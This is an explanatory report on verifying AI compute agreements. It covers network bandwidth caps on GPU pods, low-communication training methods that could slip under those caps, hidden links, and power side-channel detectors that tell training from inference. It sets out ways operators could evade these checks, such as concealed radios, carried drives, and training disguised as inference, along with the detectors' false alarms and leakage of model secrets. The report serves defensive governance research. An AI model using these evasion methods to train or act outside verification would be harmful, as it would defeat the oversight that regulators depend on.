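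At that speed, a full exchange of gradients would take 75 days instead of a few seconds. Even with the economical methods, an exchange that should take about ten minutes would take 18 hours. The limit also works against pipeline parallelism in an example where an operator claims to be running inference on 128 pods but secretly trains one very deep model across them, with 5,000 activations per token. The line between two pods could carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if compression improved that 100-fold, while Meta's training run processed 2.6 million per second.

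However, loading the model into the pod would also take 75 days, since its weights are as large as its gradients. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose network equipment with a physical switch. In one position the pod communicates at 1 Mb/s, and in the other at a normal speed such as 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The switch's position is visible to inspectors and cameras. The operator might be allowed to use the fast position once every 48 hours to load a new model, which would take about 16 seconds.

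The length of the fast period matters because in ten minutes at 400 Gb/s, a pod could send out 30,000 GB, or 37 complete sets of gradients. A verifier could reduce this risk by making the fast path one-way, using an optical fibre with a transmitter only at its outer end. The operator could then load a model quickly but would have to send everything out over the slow line, where updated weights would take 75 days to leave.

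The equipment's physical design must also limit its speed. A modern network switch can hold a port to 1 Mb/s, but it does so in software, and the handle on the front might only change a firmware setting while appearing to change the wiring. To rule this out, inspectors would need to supply the equipment themselves or take random samples apart. Ordinary Ethernet cables would not impose the limit, since they typically carry at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times the proposed maximum. Scher and Thiergart expect that the hand-operated switch would probably require new hardware, although plugging and unplugging cables would work at first.

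The limit leaves little room for error in the estimate for inference. The 85 KB/s figure is extrapolated from measurements on 16 GPUs to 128, which Scher and Thiergart identify as a major source of error. If chips in larger pods each process twice as many tokens, honest inference would need 170 KB/s and exceed the limit. Newer, faster chips would have the same effect. Operators could compensate by using smaller pods or by compressing the text, which Scher and Thiergart think could reduce a token to less than one bit.

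Commercial chatbots that display their answers word by word currently tend to send each token in a separate package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the packaging at about 200 bytes per token, roughly 100 times the size of a 17-bit token. A pod sending 8,000 tokens per second this way would need 1.6 MB/s, nearly 13 times the limit, so the operator would have to add the packaging on an ordinary server outside the pod.

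A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also uses bandwidth, but to decide which chips count as one cluster. Its definition includes computers whose combined links exceed 25 Gb/s, 25,000 times the proposed limit for a pod. Chips that are in the same place or work together over a network also count, so an operator could not escape the definition just by installing slower cables.

Like other caps on cluster size, the 1 Mb/s limit does not require operators to reveal their code, data or weights. Governments could also change the limit by replacing network equipment if training methods or safety needs changed. But this also makes the limit easy to abandon, since a state that left the agreement could reconnect its pods with fast cables. The limit also does not stop inference that produces training data for another model. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limit would lose much of its value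 if generating such data became the main cost of training.

### Images and video

The calculation applies only to text. A single 500-kilobyte picture takes four seconds to leave a pod at 1 Mb/s, and one high-definition video stream of 5 Mb/s needs five times the permitted bandwidth. If each of the 128 chips produced one picture every ten seconds, the pod would need 6.4 MB/s, which is 51 times the limit and about half of what Scher and Thiergart think economical training would need. A verifier who raised the limit enough for a busy image service would lose most of the protection it gives against training.

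Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to solve this problem. One option is to keep most pods for text and allow a few to handle images under closer supervision. Another is to compress images inside the pod and restore them outside, which they expect to be difficult. A third is to relax the limit only for incoming data, so that a model can receive images and video but output only text. This should preserve much of the protection, because a pod taking part in training must send results as well as receive them. This option would still rule out services that generate images, which would be a considerable commercial loss.

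### Confirming that no other link exists

The official cable's low bandwidth proves little if the pod also has a faster, unofficial cable. Inspectors can start by tracing every cable that leaves the pod to check that it ends at the approved equipment. They then have to seal the unused ports and compare the wiring with photographs from the previous visit.

A bandwidth limit has to apply to everything that crosses the boundary of the pod, not just to the AI chips' own ports. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data can travel from an AI chip to the server's main processor and from there to other chips. This route is slower than a direct link between chips, but a modern server's ordinary network connection still carries thousands of times more than 1 Mb/s. The limit also has to cover the separate network that technicians use to monitor and restart machines.

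Scher and Thiergart warn that about 500 Mb/s, the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a training run, so a small hidden radio could defeat the bandwidth limit. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks radio waves. The cage would need large openings for power and cooling, since a pod of 128 H100s uses about 170 kilowatts. The power leads would also need filters because they can carry signals.

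A technician could also carry data between pods on a storage drive. The 812 GB of gradients would fit on one pocket-sized drive. Carrying one drive out of each pod every day would move data at an average of 9.4 MB/s, which is 75 times the permitted rate and not far below what economical training would need. Inspectors would have to control drives as well as cables, and check replacement parts for storage that should not be there.

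The operator needs only one good hidden link per pod. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few compromised devices could act as a bridge, combining the gradients inside each group of chips and secretly sending out only the average. This weakens one of the usual arguments for hardware limits. Burga's draft rule asks for protection that is costly to circumvent, for instance because the cost grows with the number of chips an operator wants to release from the limit. With a bridge, the cost grows only with the number of pods. A cluster of 16,384 chips has 128 pods of this size, so the operator would need 128 bridges.

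As with seals, having many bridges to find helps the inspectors unless one method of concealment works on all of them. If inspectors had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each bridge, the operator would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of hiding all 128.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of the whole scheme as high, with a development time of less than two years, and expect that the problem of secret communication devices can be solved. Cankaya and colleagues, who are more reserved, propose a device that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which works only if no traffic can bypass it. They assume that somebody physically monitors the site, and they do not address how to detect hidden transmitters. Neither work reports a trial in which inspectors searched a real pod for a concealed link, so the chance that inspectors would find such a link is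 unknown.

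## Training over slow links

A cap on a pod's bandwidth is useful only while training needs far more communication than inference. Newer training methods have reduced that need more than a thousandfold. If the trend went far enough, a pod could take part in a secret training run with no more traffic than a chatbot produces, and no cap could block the training without also blocking the chatbot. Most researchers who work on these methods want to combine chips in distant data centres or let volunteers pool theirs over the internet, not to evade rules.

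### Exchanging updates less often

Pods in an ordinary training run average their gradients after every batch. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which lets each pod work alone for much longer. All pods start from the same weights. Each trains its copy on its own data for perhaps 100 batches, or steps, and then calculates how much each weight has changed. The pods average these changes, use the average to update the weights they started from, and begin the next round with identical copies. A set of changes is as large as a set of gradients, but the pods send one only every 100 steps, so they need a hundredth of the bandwidth.

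The copies diverge between exchanges. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* explains that two copies may each be heading towards a good solution while their average is a poor one. The problem grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one group of chips to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation to match the quality of a single cluster.

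The original DiLoCo still sends each update in one burst. A later version divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while the chips keep training. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this lowers the peak bandwidth as well as the total. The later version would suit an operator under a bandwidth limit, because a slow line could carry data continuously.

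### Sending smaller updates

Pods can also shrink each update. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, for instance 2 instead of 16. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so many methods add error feedback, in which each pod records what it did not send and adds it to the next update. A change too small to send in one round can then build up until it is large enough.

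When Scher and Thiergart proposed their limit in 2024, the evidence for these savings came mostly from small models. DiLoCo had matched ordinary training at 150 million parameters (weights) with 500 steps between exchanges. A follow-up with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than ordinary training when exchanges were 125 steps apart, and worse still when they were 500 apart. Another method, CocktailSGD, had compressed gradients 117-fold without loss of quality, but only for fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model.

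Scher and Thiergart therefore allowed for a hundredfold saving from each technique. A pod in their Llama 3.1 example would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, and they base their proposed limit of 1 Mb/s on this rate. They call the adjustment rough, partly because nobody had shown that the two savings multiply.

### Larger runs in 2025 and 2026

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind reported by July 2026. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. They computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates, which took 70 seconds on average at download speeds of 500 Mb/s and upload speeds of 110 Mb/s. The chips were therefore busy about 94.5 per cent of the time.

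The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against Llama's 84.3. Nobody trained an identical model over fast links, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the slow links. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

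Google's researchers made matched comparisons with ordinary training in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, using models of up to 9 billion parameters trained across eight groups of chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Their main aim was to keep training going when chips fail, so they had little reason to reduce traffic further.

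Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, tested how large the savings can be. They applied the compression method behind Covenant-72B to smaller models and varied the interval between exchanges and the share of values sent. They measured quality by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

### Recomputing the margin

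A short formula makes it possible to compare these results. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If a pod performs *C* operations per second, processes *T* tokens between exchanges and sends *b* bytes per weight, its average upload is

*C* × *b* ÷ (6 × *T*).

Model size cancels out because a larger model produces larger updates but also takes longer to process each token. For 128 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, *C* is 5.12 × 10¹⁶. In the Covenant-72B training run, participants sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, an average of 0.027 bytes per weight. Each participant processed about 12 million tokens between exchanges.

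| Method | Bytes per weight | Tokens between exchanges | Upload per pod | Multiple of 1 Mb/s | Loss (ordinary training in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 131,000 | 130 GB/s | 1 million | – |
| The 2024 allowance | 0.02 | 13 million | 13 MB/s | 104 | Not tested |
| Covenant-72B | 0.027 | 12 million | 20 MB/s | 158 | No matched run |
| 512M parameters, 15 steps, 3.12% of values | 0.034 | 7.9 million | 36 MB/s | 290 | 2.70 (2.69) |
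| 512M parameters, 15 steps, 0.78% of values | 0.011 | 7.9 million | 12 MB/s | 92 | 2.79 (2.69) |
| 512M parameters, 100 steps, 0.78% of values | 0.011 | 52 million | 1.7 MB/s | 14 | 3.09 (2.69) |

The 2024 allowance is still roughly right, since the largest run so far would need slightly more bandwidth than Scher and Thiergart assumed. If the reported 70 seconds covered the whole upload, Covenant-72B's files were about half the size calculated here, and the multiple is nearer 80.

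Going much further made the small models much worse. With the settings in the last row, a model with 512 million parameters ended up with a higher loss than the 2.91 that Sarfi and colleagues got by training a 178-million-parameter model normally, with about an eighth of the computation. The two ways of sending less data also interfere with each other, because an update contains more information after a longer interval, so pods have to send a larger share of it.

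Larger models seem to tolerate infrequent exchanges better. A model with 2 billion parameters, trained by 16 workers with 50 steps between exchanges, reached a loss of 2.36, against 2.34 for ordinary training, although the workers sent only 6.25 per cent of the values. Researchers are also refining the methods. For example, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronisation with approximate synchronisation, so chips spend less time waiting. The last row therefore shows a weakness of present methods, not a permanent barrier.

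Faster inference may threaten the margin more than better training methods do, because a limit has to let honest inference traffic through. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that 72 current GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 could need 1.4 MB/s, more than 11 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. They propose a cap of 1 MB/s for their test cluster. If a pod of 128 H100s had the same cap, a training run like Covenant-72B would exceed it only 20-fold.

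Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo on real hardware, training an 8-billion-parameter model on two servers with two A100s each. Exchanging updates every 500 steps cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. Their monitor still detected the run because the updates arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, compared with about 10 KB/s for text inference. An operator could smooth out the bursts, but 100 GB spread over the roughly 80 minutes that ordinary training would have taken is still 20 MB/s. Adding compression like Covenant-72B's would reduce that to about 0.3 MB/s, which is below the cap, so a cap that restrains 128 chips can be far too loose for a run this small.

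### Splitting a model by layers

An operator could also use pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds only a few of the model's layers. Traffic between pods then depends on the number of tokens and the number of activations per token, because no pod has to send an update for every weight.

In Scher and Thiergart's example of a very deep model split across 128 pods, a 1 Mb/s line carries only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Even at the higher rate, the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B would take 28 years.

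Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research has achieved compression on that scale, training a model with 8 billion parameters while shrinking its activations up to 100-fold. Wider models also suit pipelines, because doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. The extra width keeps the chips busier for each token sent, but it does not increase the number of tokens the link can carry.

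Shorter chains would help the operator more. If the 128 pods formed 64 pairs, each pair could process 1,250 tokens per second. Together they could process 80,000 tokens per second, enough to finish the 1.1 trillion tokens in about five months. But each pair would hold its own copy of the model, and the pairs would have to exchange weight updates over the same slow lines. DiLoCo tries to solve this problem, but the operator would have less bandwidth left for it.

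### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

These calculations concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, where it writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference, and according to Epoch AI it used four times as much computation as adjusting the weights in INTELLECT-2, a run that the company Prime Intellect spread over the internet.

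A bandwidth limit barely affects this work. In the Llama example, a pod writes about 8,000 tokens per second and a training pod reads about 21,000, so two or three writing pods could supply one training pod, and sending all the text would take less than 1 Mb/s. The writing pods need new weights occasionally, but they can use a version several updates old. For a model of Llama's size, an update compressed like Covenant-72B's would take about 25 hours to send over the slow link. The operator could also send weights over the fast connection that the rules allow every 48 hours for loading models.

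Synthetic data creates the same gap. Hundreds of pods could generate training text for another model, and to an inspector they would look like pods serving customers. The limit would still keep the computation that updates the weights to about what one pod can do alone. A rule based on total training computation would not cover the computation used to generate the text unless it also counted inference.

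Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA as another gap. This method trains only a small fraction of the weights, so its updates are small. If the fraction were 1 per cent, a run like Covenant-72B would need 0.2 MB/s instead of 20 MB/s, which is less than twice the proposed limit. LoRA is mainly a fine-tuning method, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether it could work for pretraining.

### Tightening the limit

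A verifier could respond by lowering the limit. If operators compressed text to one bit per token instead of 17, legitimate traffic would fall 17-fold, and the verifier could lower the limit by the same factor. The margin over a run like Covenant-72B would then rise from about 160 to 2,700. Operators would have to install the compression software inside the pods and accept less room for bursts of demand.

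Separate caps for uploads and downloads would be easier to introduce. The Llama pod downloads up to 85 KB/s but uploads only 17 KB/s, so an upload cap of 25 KB/s would leave the same headroom for uploads as the present proposal leaves for downloads. Every pod in a shared training run has to upload its results, and a run like Covenant-72B would exceed this upload cap almost 800-fold.

Smaller pods would limit what an operator can train without any outside link. A single pod of 128 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 6.2 years. It would take about seven months to reach 10²⁴, the level at which a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, while a pod of 16 would take five years. The verifier would also have to cut the bandwidth to an eighth, because 16 chips need only an eighth as much for training as 128 do. Smaller pods would be worse for commercial use, because they run inference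 on large models less efficiently, and Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision does not fit on eight H100s.

None of these measures covers chips that inspectors do not know about. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates an operator who trains across secret sites, each no more powerful than 16 H100s, for up to two years. The hardware needed to reach 10²⁵ operations would cost $13 million if each site had a 1 Gb/s connection, $31 million at 100 Mb/s, $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s. The simulation suggests that costs rise steeply once links are slow enough, though it extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The proposed pod limit would allow each chip one-eightieth of the bandwidth it would have on the slowest of these connections.

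The paper nevertheless rejects bandwidth caps for hidden sites, because a government would have to slow household broadband to impose them. It recommends chip registers, whistleblower programmes and inspections instead. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that inspecting one site may produce evidence that exposes the rest of the network.

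### How much a limit still slows training

If links were limited to 1 megabit per second, pods training together the way Covenant-72B's participants did would spend more than 99 per cent of their time waiting. About 160 linked pods, or 20,000 chips, would do as much useful work as one pod alone. At 1 megabyte per second, the break-even point is 20 pods, or about 2,500 chips. An operator with more chips than the break-even number still gains by linking them, so a limit's effect depends heavily on how many chips the operator has.

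| H100s available | Time to 10²⁵ operations, no limit | 1 MB/s per pod | 1 Mb/s per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 19 months | 6 years, using one pod alone |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 57 days | 15 months |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 46 days |

These times are probably too short for the largest fleets, because they ignore the loss of quality from averaging so many copies. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 100,000 chips in 781 pods would need 3.7 times as much computation, which would lengthen training from 15 months to nearly five years. A million chips would need 5.7 times as much and would take about nine months at 1 Mb/s. Nobody has tested the rule at that scale, and better methods could reduce the extra computation.

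Inspectors also need a chip count, because the time a bandwidth limit adds to a training run depends on how many chips the operator has. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* points out that distributed training lets owners pool their chips but doesn't add any. If inspectors can establish that an operator has about 100,000 H100s, a 1 Mb/s limit would give them at least a year to notice a forbidden pretraining run that would otherwise take three days. For an operator with a million, they would have to lower the limit or inspect much more often.

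## Telling training from inference at the chip's power supply

A bandwidth limit gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden training run, but they still need a way to detect it. One option is to measure each chip's electricity use. Training and inference consist of different operations, and a chip's power draw changes from one operation to the next. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) detected these changes with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The signal differed between types of operation and dropped sharply in the pauses between operations. It also depended on the amount of data, but not on the numbers the chip was calculating.

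### Power draw in training and inference

Each iteration of training has three steps:

- In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers and measures how wrong the predictions are. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, so power is high.
- In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to calculate the gradients. A typical layer needs two multiplications here, compared with one in the forward pass. According to Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, this step lasts longer and its power varies more.
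- In the optimizer update, the chip uses the gradients to adjust the weights. It does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data to and from memory. The arithmetic units spend most of this step waiting, so power falls.

Figures in *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) show that moving data takes much longer than arithmetic during the update. A common method moves 16 bytes per weight and performs about a dozen calculations on each gradient. For a model with 8 billion weights, moving the resulting 128 GB would take about 30 milliseconds at the highest memory speed the paper reports measuring on an H200 GPU, while the arithmetic alone would take a millisecond or two.

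The update is also short compared with the other steps. Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, timed six language models on a server with four A100s. The forward pass took 29 to 34 per cent of each iteration, the backward pass 58 to 65 per cent, and updating the weights and synchronising the chips 3 to 11 per cent.

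Text inference has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, in a forward pass that draws high power for the same reason as in training. It then produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must read the model's weights from memory again. With 8 billion weights of two bytes each, this read takes about 4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than a fiftieth of a millisecond. Serving many users together produces more tokens per read, but *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) still found that GPUs running language models generally draw much less than their rated maximum power.

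### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a verifier could use its own instrument to distinguish training from inference. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one H200, which is similar in speed to the H100 but has more memory. A changing current in the cable induces a voltage in the coil, so the coil registers fluctuations in power but not its steady level.

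The recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each, which gave 680 recordings. Another 250 came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI models, including sorting, random-number generation and an idle chip. Each of the 930 recordings lasted five seconds and contained about 50 million measurements, taken at 10 MHz.

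A program reduced each recording to 30 features, of which 22 describe how the signal is distributed across frequencies and eight describe its timing, such as how often the chip switches between active and quiet periods. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, then sorted the recordings in two stages, first separating AI from other work and then training from inference. To test the detector on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been the test group once.

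The detector classified 97 per cent of the recordings correctly. Accuracy alone can flatter a detector, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training, and a program that always answered "training" would be right 55 per cent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report F1, which combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of recordings labelled as training that really were training, and recall (*R*) is the share of training recordings that the detector found. Then

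F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

The macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for training, inference and other work, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The detector scored 0.955, while a program that always answered "training" would score 0.24.

The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. It appears in the recording as a short, deep dip with a different mix of frequencies from the passes around it. An operator cannot omit it, because this step changes the model. The low-communication training methods that weaken bandwidth limits also keep it, since each pod still updates its own copy of the model after every batch.

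A much cheaper recorder would probably be enough. Accuracy was still 94.6 per cent when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold to 38 kHz, which an ordinary computer sound card can exceed. Almost all the useful signal lies below 20 kHz.

### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings in which they tried to make training look like inference, using four disguises on each of the 17 models. The table shows how often the detector recognised the training. The strengthened detector was also trained on disguised recordings. One test used disguises absent from its training data, and the other used models absent from that data.

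| Type of training | Original detector | Strengthened, new disguise | Strengthened, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rearranged weight update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed processing | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Small updates mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

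The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals and reflect differences among the 17 models. In the hardest case, the update took up only about 1 per cent of the recording, so it barely affected features calculated over the full five seconds.

The added rule looks for a single dip instead. It finds the 20 milliseconds with the weakest signal and measures how far the signal there falls below the recording's median. A fall from 100 to 32 gives a depth of 0.68, which is typical of the hardest disguise. The depth is close to zero during the forward and backward passes. An idle or slowed chip can also produce a dip, so the rule checks that most of the signal within the dip lies below 10 kHz, as it does during an update.

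The result of at least 98 per cent is weaker evidence than it appears. The software had not been trained on this disguise, but its designers wrote the rule after seeing what had escaped detection. They also set the rule's threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their own undisguised recordings. When they set the threshold on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added some false alarms.

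On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report speeds, disguised training was 28 to 69 per cent slower than ordinary training of all the weights. At those rates, a 29-day run would take between 40 and 94 days. The disguise that was hardest to detect also limits which weights can change, so it may not suit the training of a new model. Gargiulo and Kulp do not present their four attempts as a full test, and they leave open whether an operator could find a disguise with fewer drawbacks.

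### The chip's own readings

Nvidia's chips already report their power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic to the software that manages them. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Collecting the readings does not slow the chip or expose the model's weights or data.

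Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and retrained their detector after each round. The detector caught every run from the families it had learned from. When they withheld one family at a time, it recognised 95.2 per cent of its runs on average, or 92.2 per cent if the average includes disguises designed with knowledge of the detector's internal workings. The lowest figure for any family was 42.6 per cent. Across the whole collection, including disguises it had learned from, the detector was right 98.2 per cent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp cite this figure as the average for withheld disguises, which makes the built-in readings look somewhat more robust than they were.

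The hardest family of disguises to detect was again small updates mixed with inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's result of 48 to 88 per cent, from recordings of five seconds instead of 15 to 60, suggests that faster measurements help. But Rahman and Tajdari designed this disguise after studying their own detector's weaknesses, so their test was probably more severe.

Their study also covers conditions that could not be tested on the single H200. On servers with up to eight GPUs, the detector recognised at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, partly because the traffic between chips is hard to hide. When they withheld all recordings from one GPU model, the detector still classified undisguised work on that model with more than 99 per cent accuracy. This is encouraging for verifiers who have to inspect new hardware, but nobody has repeated the test with an outside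 probe.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. At that rate, a verifier who took one reading from each of 10,000 chips running only inference would get about 300 false alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row from the same chip would reduce that to less than one on average if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, because a customer's unusual program might trigger the detector every time. Thousands of chips showing signs of training at the same time would be a better clue, since a large run needs them all at once.

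### Why use an outside probe

The operator's software handles the chip's readings before the verifier sees them, so an operator could record readings during honest inference and replay them during training. Improving the detector would not help. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the readings are genuine, which would require new hardware protection and an authenticated channel that depends on cryptographic keys.

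A probe that belongs to the verifier avoids this problem. To change its reading, the operator has to change what the chip does or interfere with the equipment. If inspectors collect the recordings in person, the method needs no cryptographic keys. An outside instrument can also detect side effects that the chip does not report. Using a metered plug, Rahman and Tajdari found that some disguises made the rest of a desktop computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work, an increase that did not appear in the GPU's own readings.

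The drawback is that somebody has to install the probe, seal it and check it regularly. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chip gets no power from another wire. The H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp tested is a plug-in card with its own power cable. Many large clusters use a version mounted on a shared circuit board, which has no such cable, so engineers would need to find or build another place to measure.

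The probes can be cheap. Rahman plans to test current, magnetic, heat and sound sensors on gaming GPUs priced as second-hand, and the budget in Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* lists a Rogowski coil at $150. At that price, coils for 10,000 chips would cost $1.5 million, or 0.5 per cent of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. Recorders and installation would cost extra.

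A verifier could save money by measuring only a random sample of the chips, as in a chip count, but the operator can see which cables have probes and train on the other chips. To prevent this, the verifier would have to move the probes without warning, or fit every chip with an identical sealed box and put probes in only some of them.

### Recordings of real services

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only prompt processing, not token generation. This is a serious gap because a chatbot spends much of its time generating tokens. Memory speed limits token generation just as it limits the optimizer update, so a detector that relies on quiet, memory-bound periods could confuse the two.

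The LLM-PowerTrace dataset can help fill the gap. Wang and colleagues assembled it mainly for people who plan power grids and data centres. It covers 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on four types of Nvidia GPU. For each run, it records every GPU's power draw every 100 milliseconds, the settings, and the times of events such as the arrival of a request.

The recordings show that power can cycle as regularly during inference as during training. When a fixed number of requests run together, they tend to finish at similar times and new ones replace them, so power rises while the chip processes the new prompts and falls while it generates the answers. A regular cycle therefore doesn't prove that a chip is training. Training also has a second, slower cycle, because chips largely stop computing while they save a copy of the model, and their power drops almost to the idle level.

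Power draw also depends heavily on when customers send requests. Sparse or bursty requests widened the gap between the lowest and highest draw from about 20 watts to 1,100 watts and made the fastest changes about 20 times as steep. A detector trained on steady inference might flag such swings as suspicious. Researchers can measure how often that happens by using recordings of both patterns.

The dataset is less useful for studying the update itself. Its readings are 100 milliseconds apart, so they can miss a dip that lasts 20 or 30 milliseconds, and Wang and colleagues warn that the built-in sensors on the A100 and H100 measure power for only part of the time. The dataset contains no disguised training, and the full version was not yet public in October 2026. *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, from the American national laboratory NLR, adds image generation and jobs that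 run on different numbers of servers.

### Secrets in a power trace

The measurements that reveal training can also reveal a company's secrets. Maia and colleagues reconstructed the structure of image-recognition networks, including the number, type and size of their layers, from the signal at the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp put their probe in the same place.

Even slow readings can reveal a model's design. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used a data-centre GPU's built-in power and temperature readings, taken seven times a second for two minutes, to identify a language model's family from among publicly available models. It was correct 95 per cent of the time and could also work out the model's number of layers. Nvidia responded that users with sensitive work should turn the readings off, which would also disable any monitoring that depends on them.

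Stealing weights or text is much harder, and researchers have managed it only on small devices with a probe next to the chip:

- Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extracted weights from a two-layer network on a small GPU by taking 20 billion measurements a second, 2,000 times the rate of the H200 study. At a distance of one metre they found only early signs of leakage from language models.
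- Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recovered words from a model with 1 billion weights on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. They identified 97.2 per cent of words from a list of 50 that they had recorded beforehand.

Many larger models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and the choice of experts could also leak text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed 91.2 per cent of the tokens in short passages from the choice of experts alone. They obtained the choices directly from the model but mention physical measurements as one way a spy might get them. Nobody has shown that a probe on a data-centre GPU's power cable can do this.

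A verifier could reduce the risk by recording less. An electronic filter between the probe and the recorder could block everything above 20 kHz, and both sides could test the filter before use. The filter would make attacks on weights and text much harder, with little loss of accuracy. It would not hide the model's structure, since Chaudhuri and colleagues needed only seven readings a second to infer it. A computer guarded by both sides could protect the structure too by analysing each recording on site, reporting only "training", "inference" or "other", and then deleting the recording. The verifier would then have no recording to show if the operator disputed the result.

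Some of these secrets may already be leaking through radio emissions. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues reconstructed the structure of networks from radio waves emitted by five gaming GPUs, at distances of up to six metres, and identified layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A crowded data hall would produce far more interference, but an operator worried about a verifier's probe should also consider what a visitor could learn with an antenna in a backpack.

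### From one chip to a large training run

The largest model in the H200 study has 21 billion weights and fits on one chip, while large training runs use thousands of chips and have much longer iterations. Gargiulo and Kulp chose their settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds per batch, so about a fifth of five-second recordings would contain no update. Longer recordings would solve that problem.

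The update may also be much briefer. When 128 chips share Llama's 405 billion weights, each has about 3.2 billion to update. At 16 bytes per weight, this would take an H200 about 12 milliseconds at full memory speed, or 0.2 per cent of the iteration, a smaller share than in the hardest disguise. But chips in a large run also pause to exchange gradients, and Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to detect. No published study has put an outside probe on a chip in a run of that size.

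Changes in ordinary software could also alter the signal. For example, Kukreja and colleagues merge the weight update into the backward pass to save memory, and how this affects detection is unknown.

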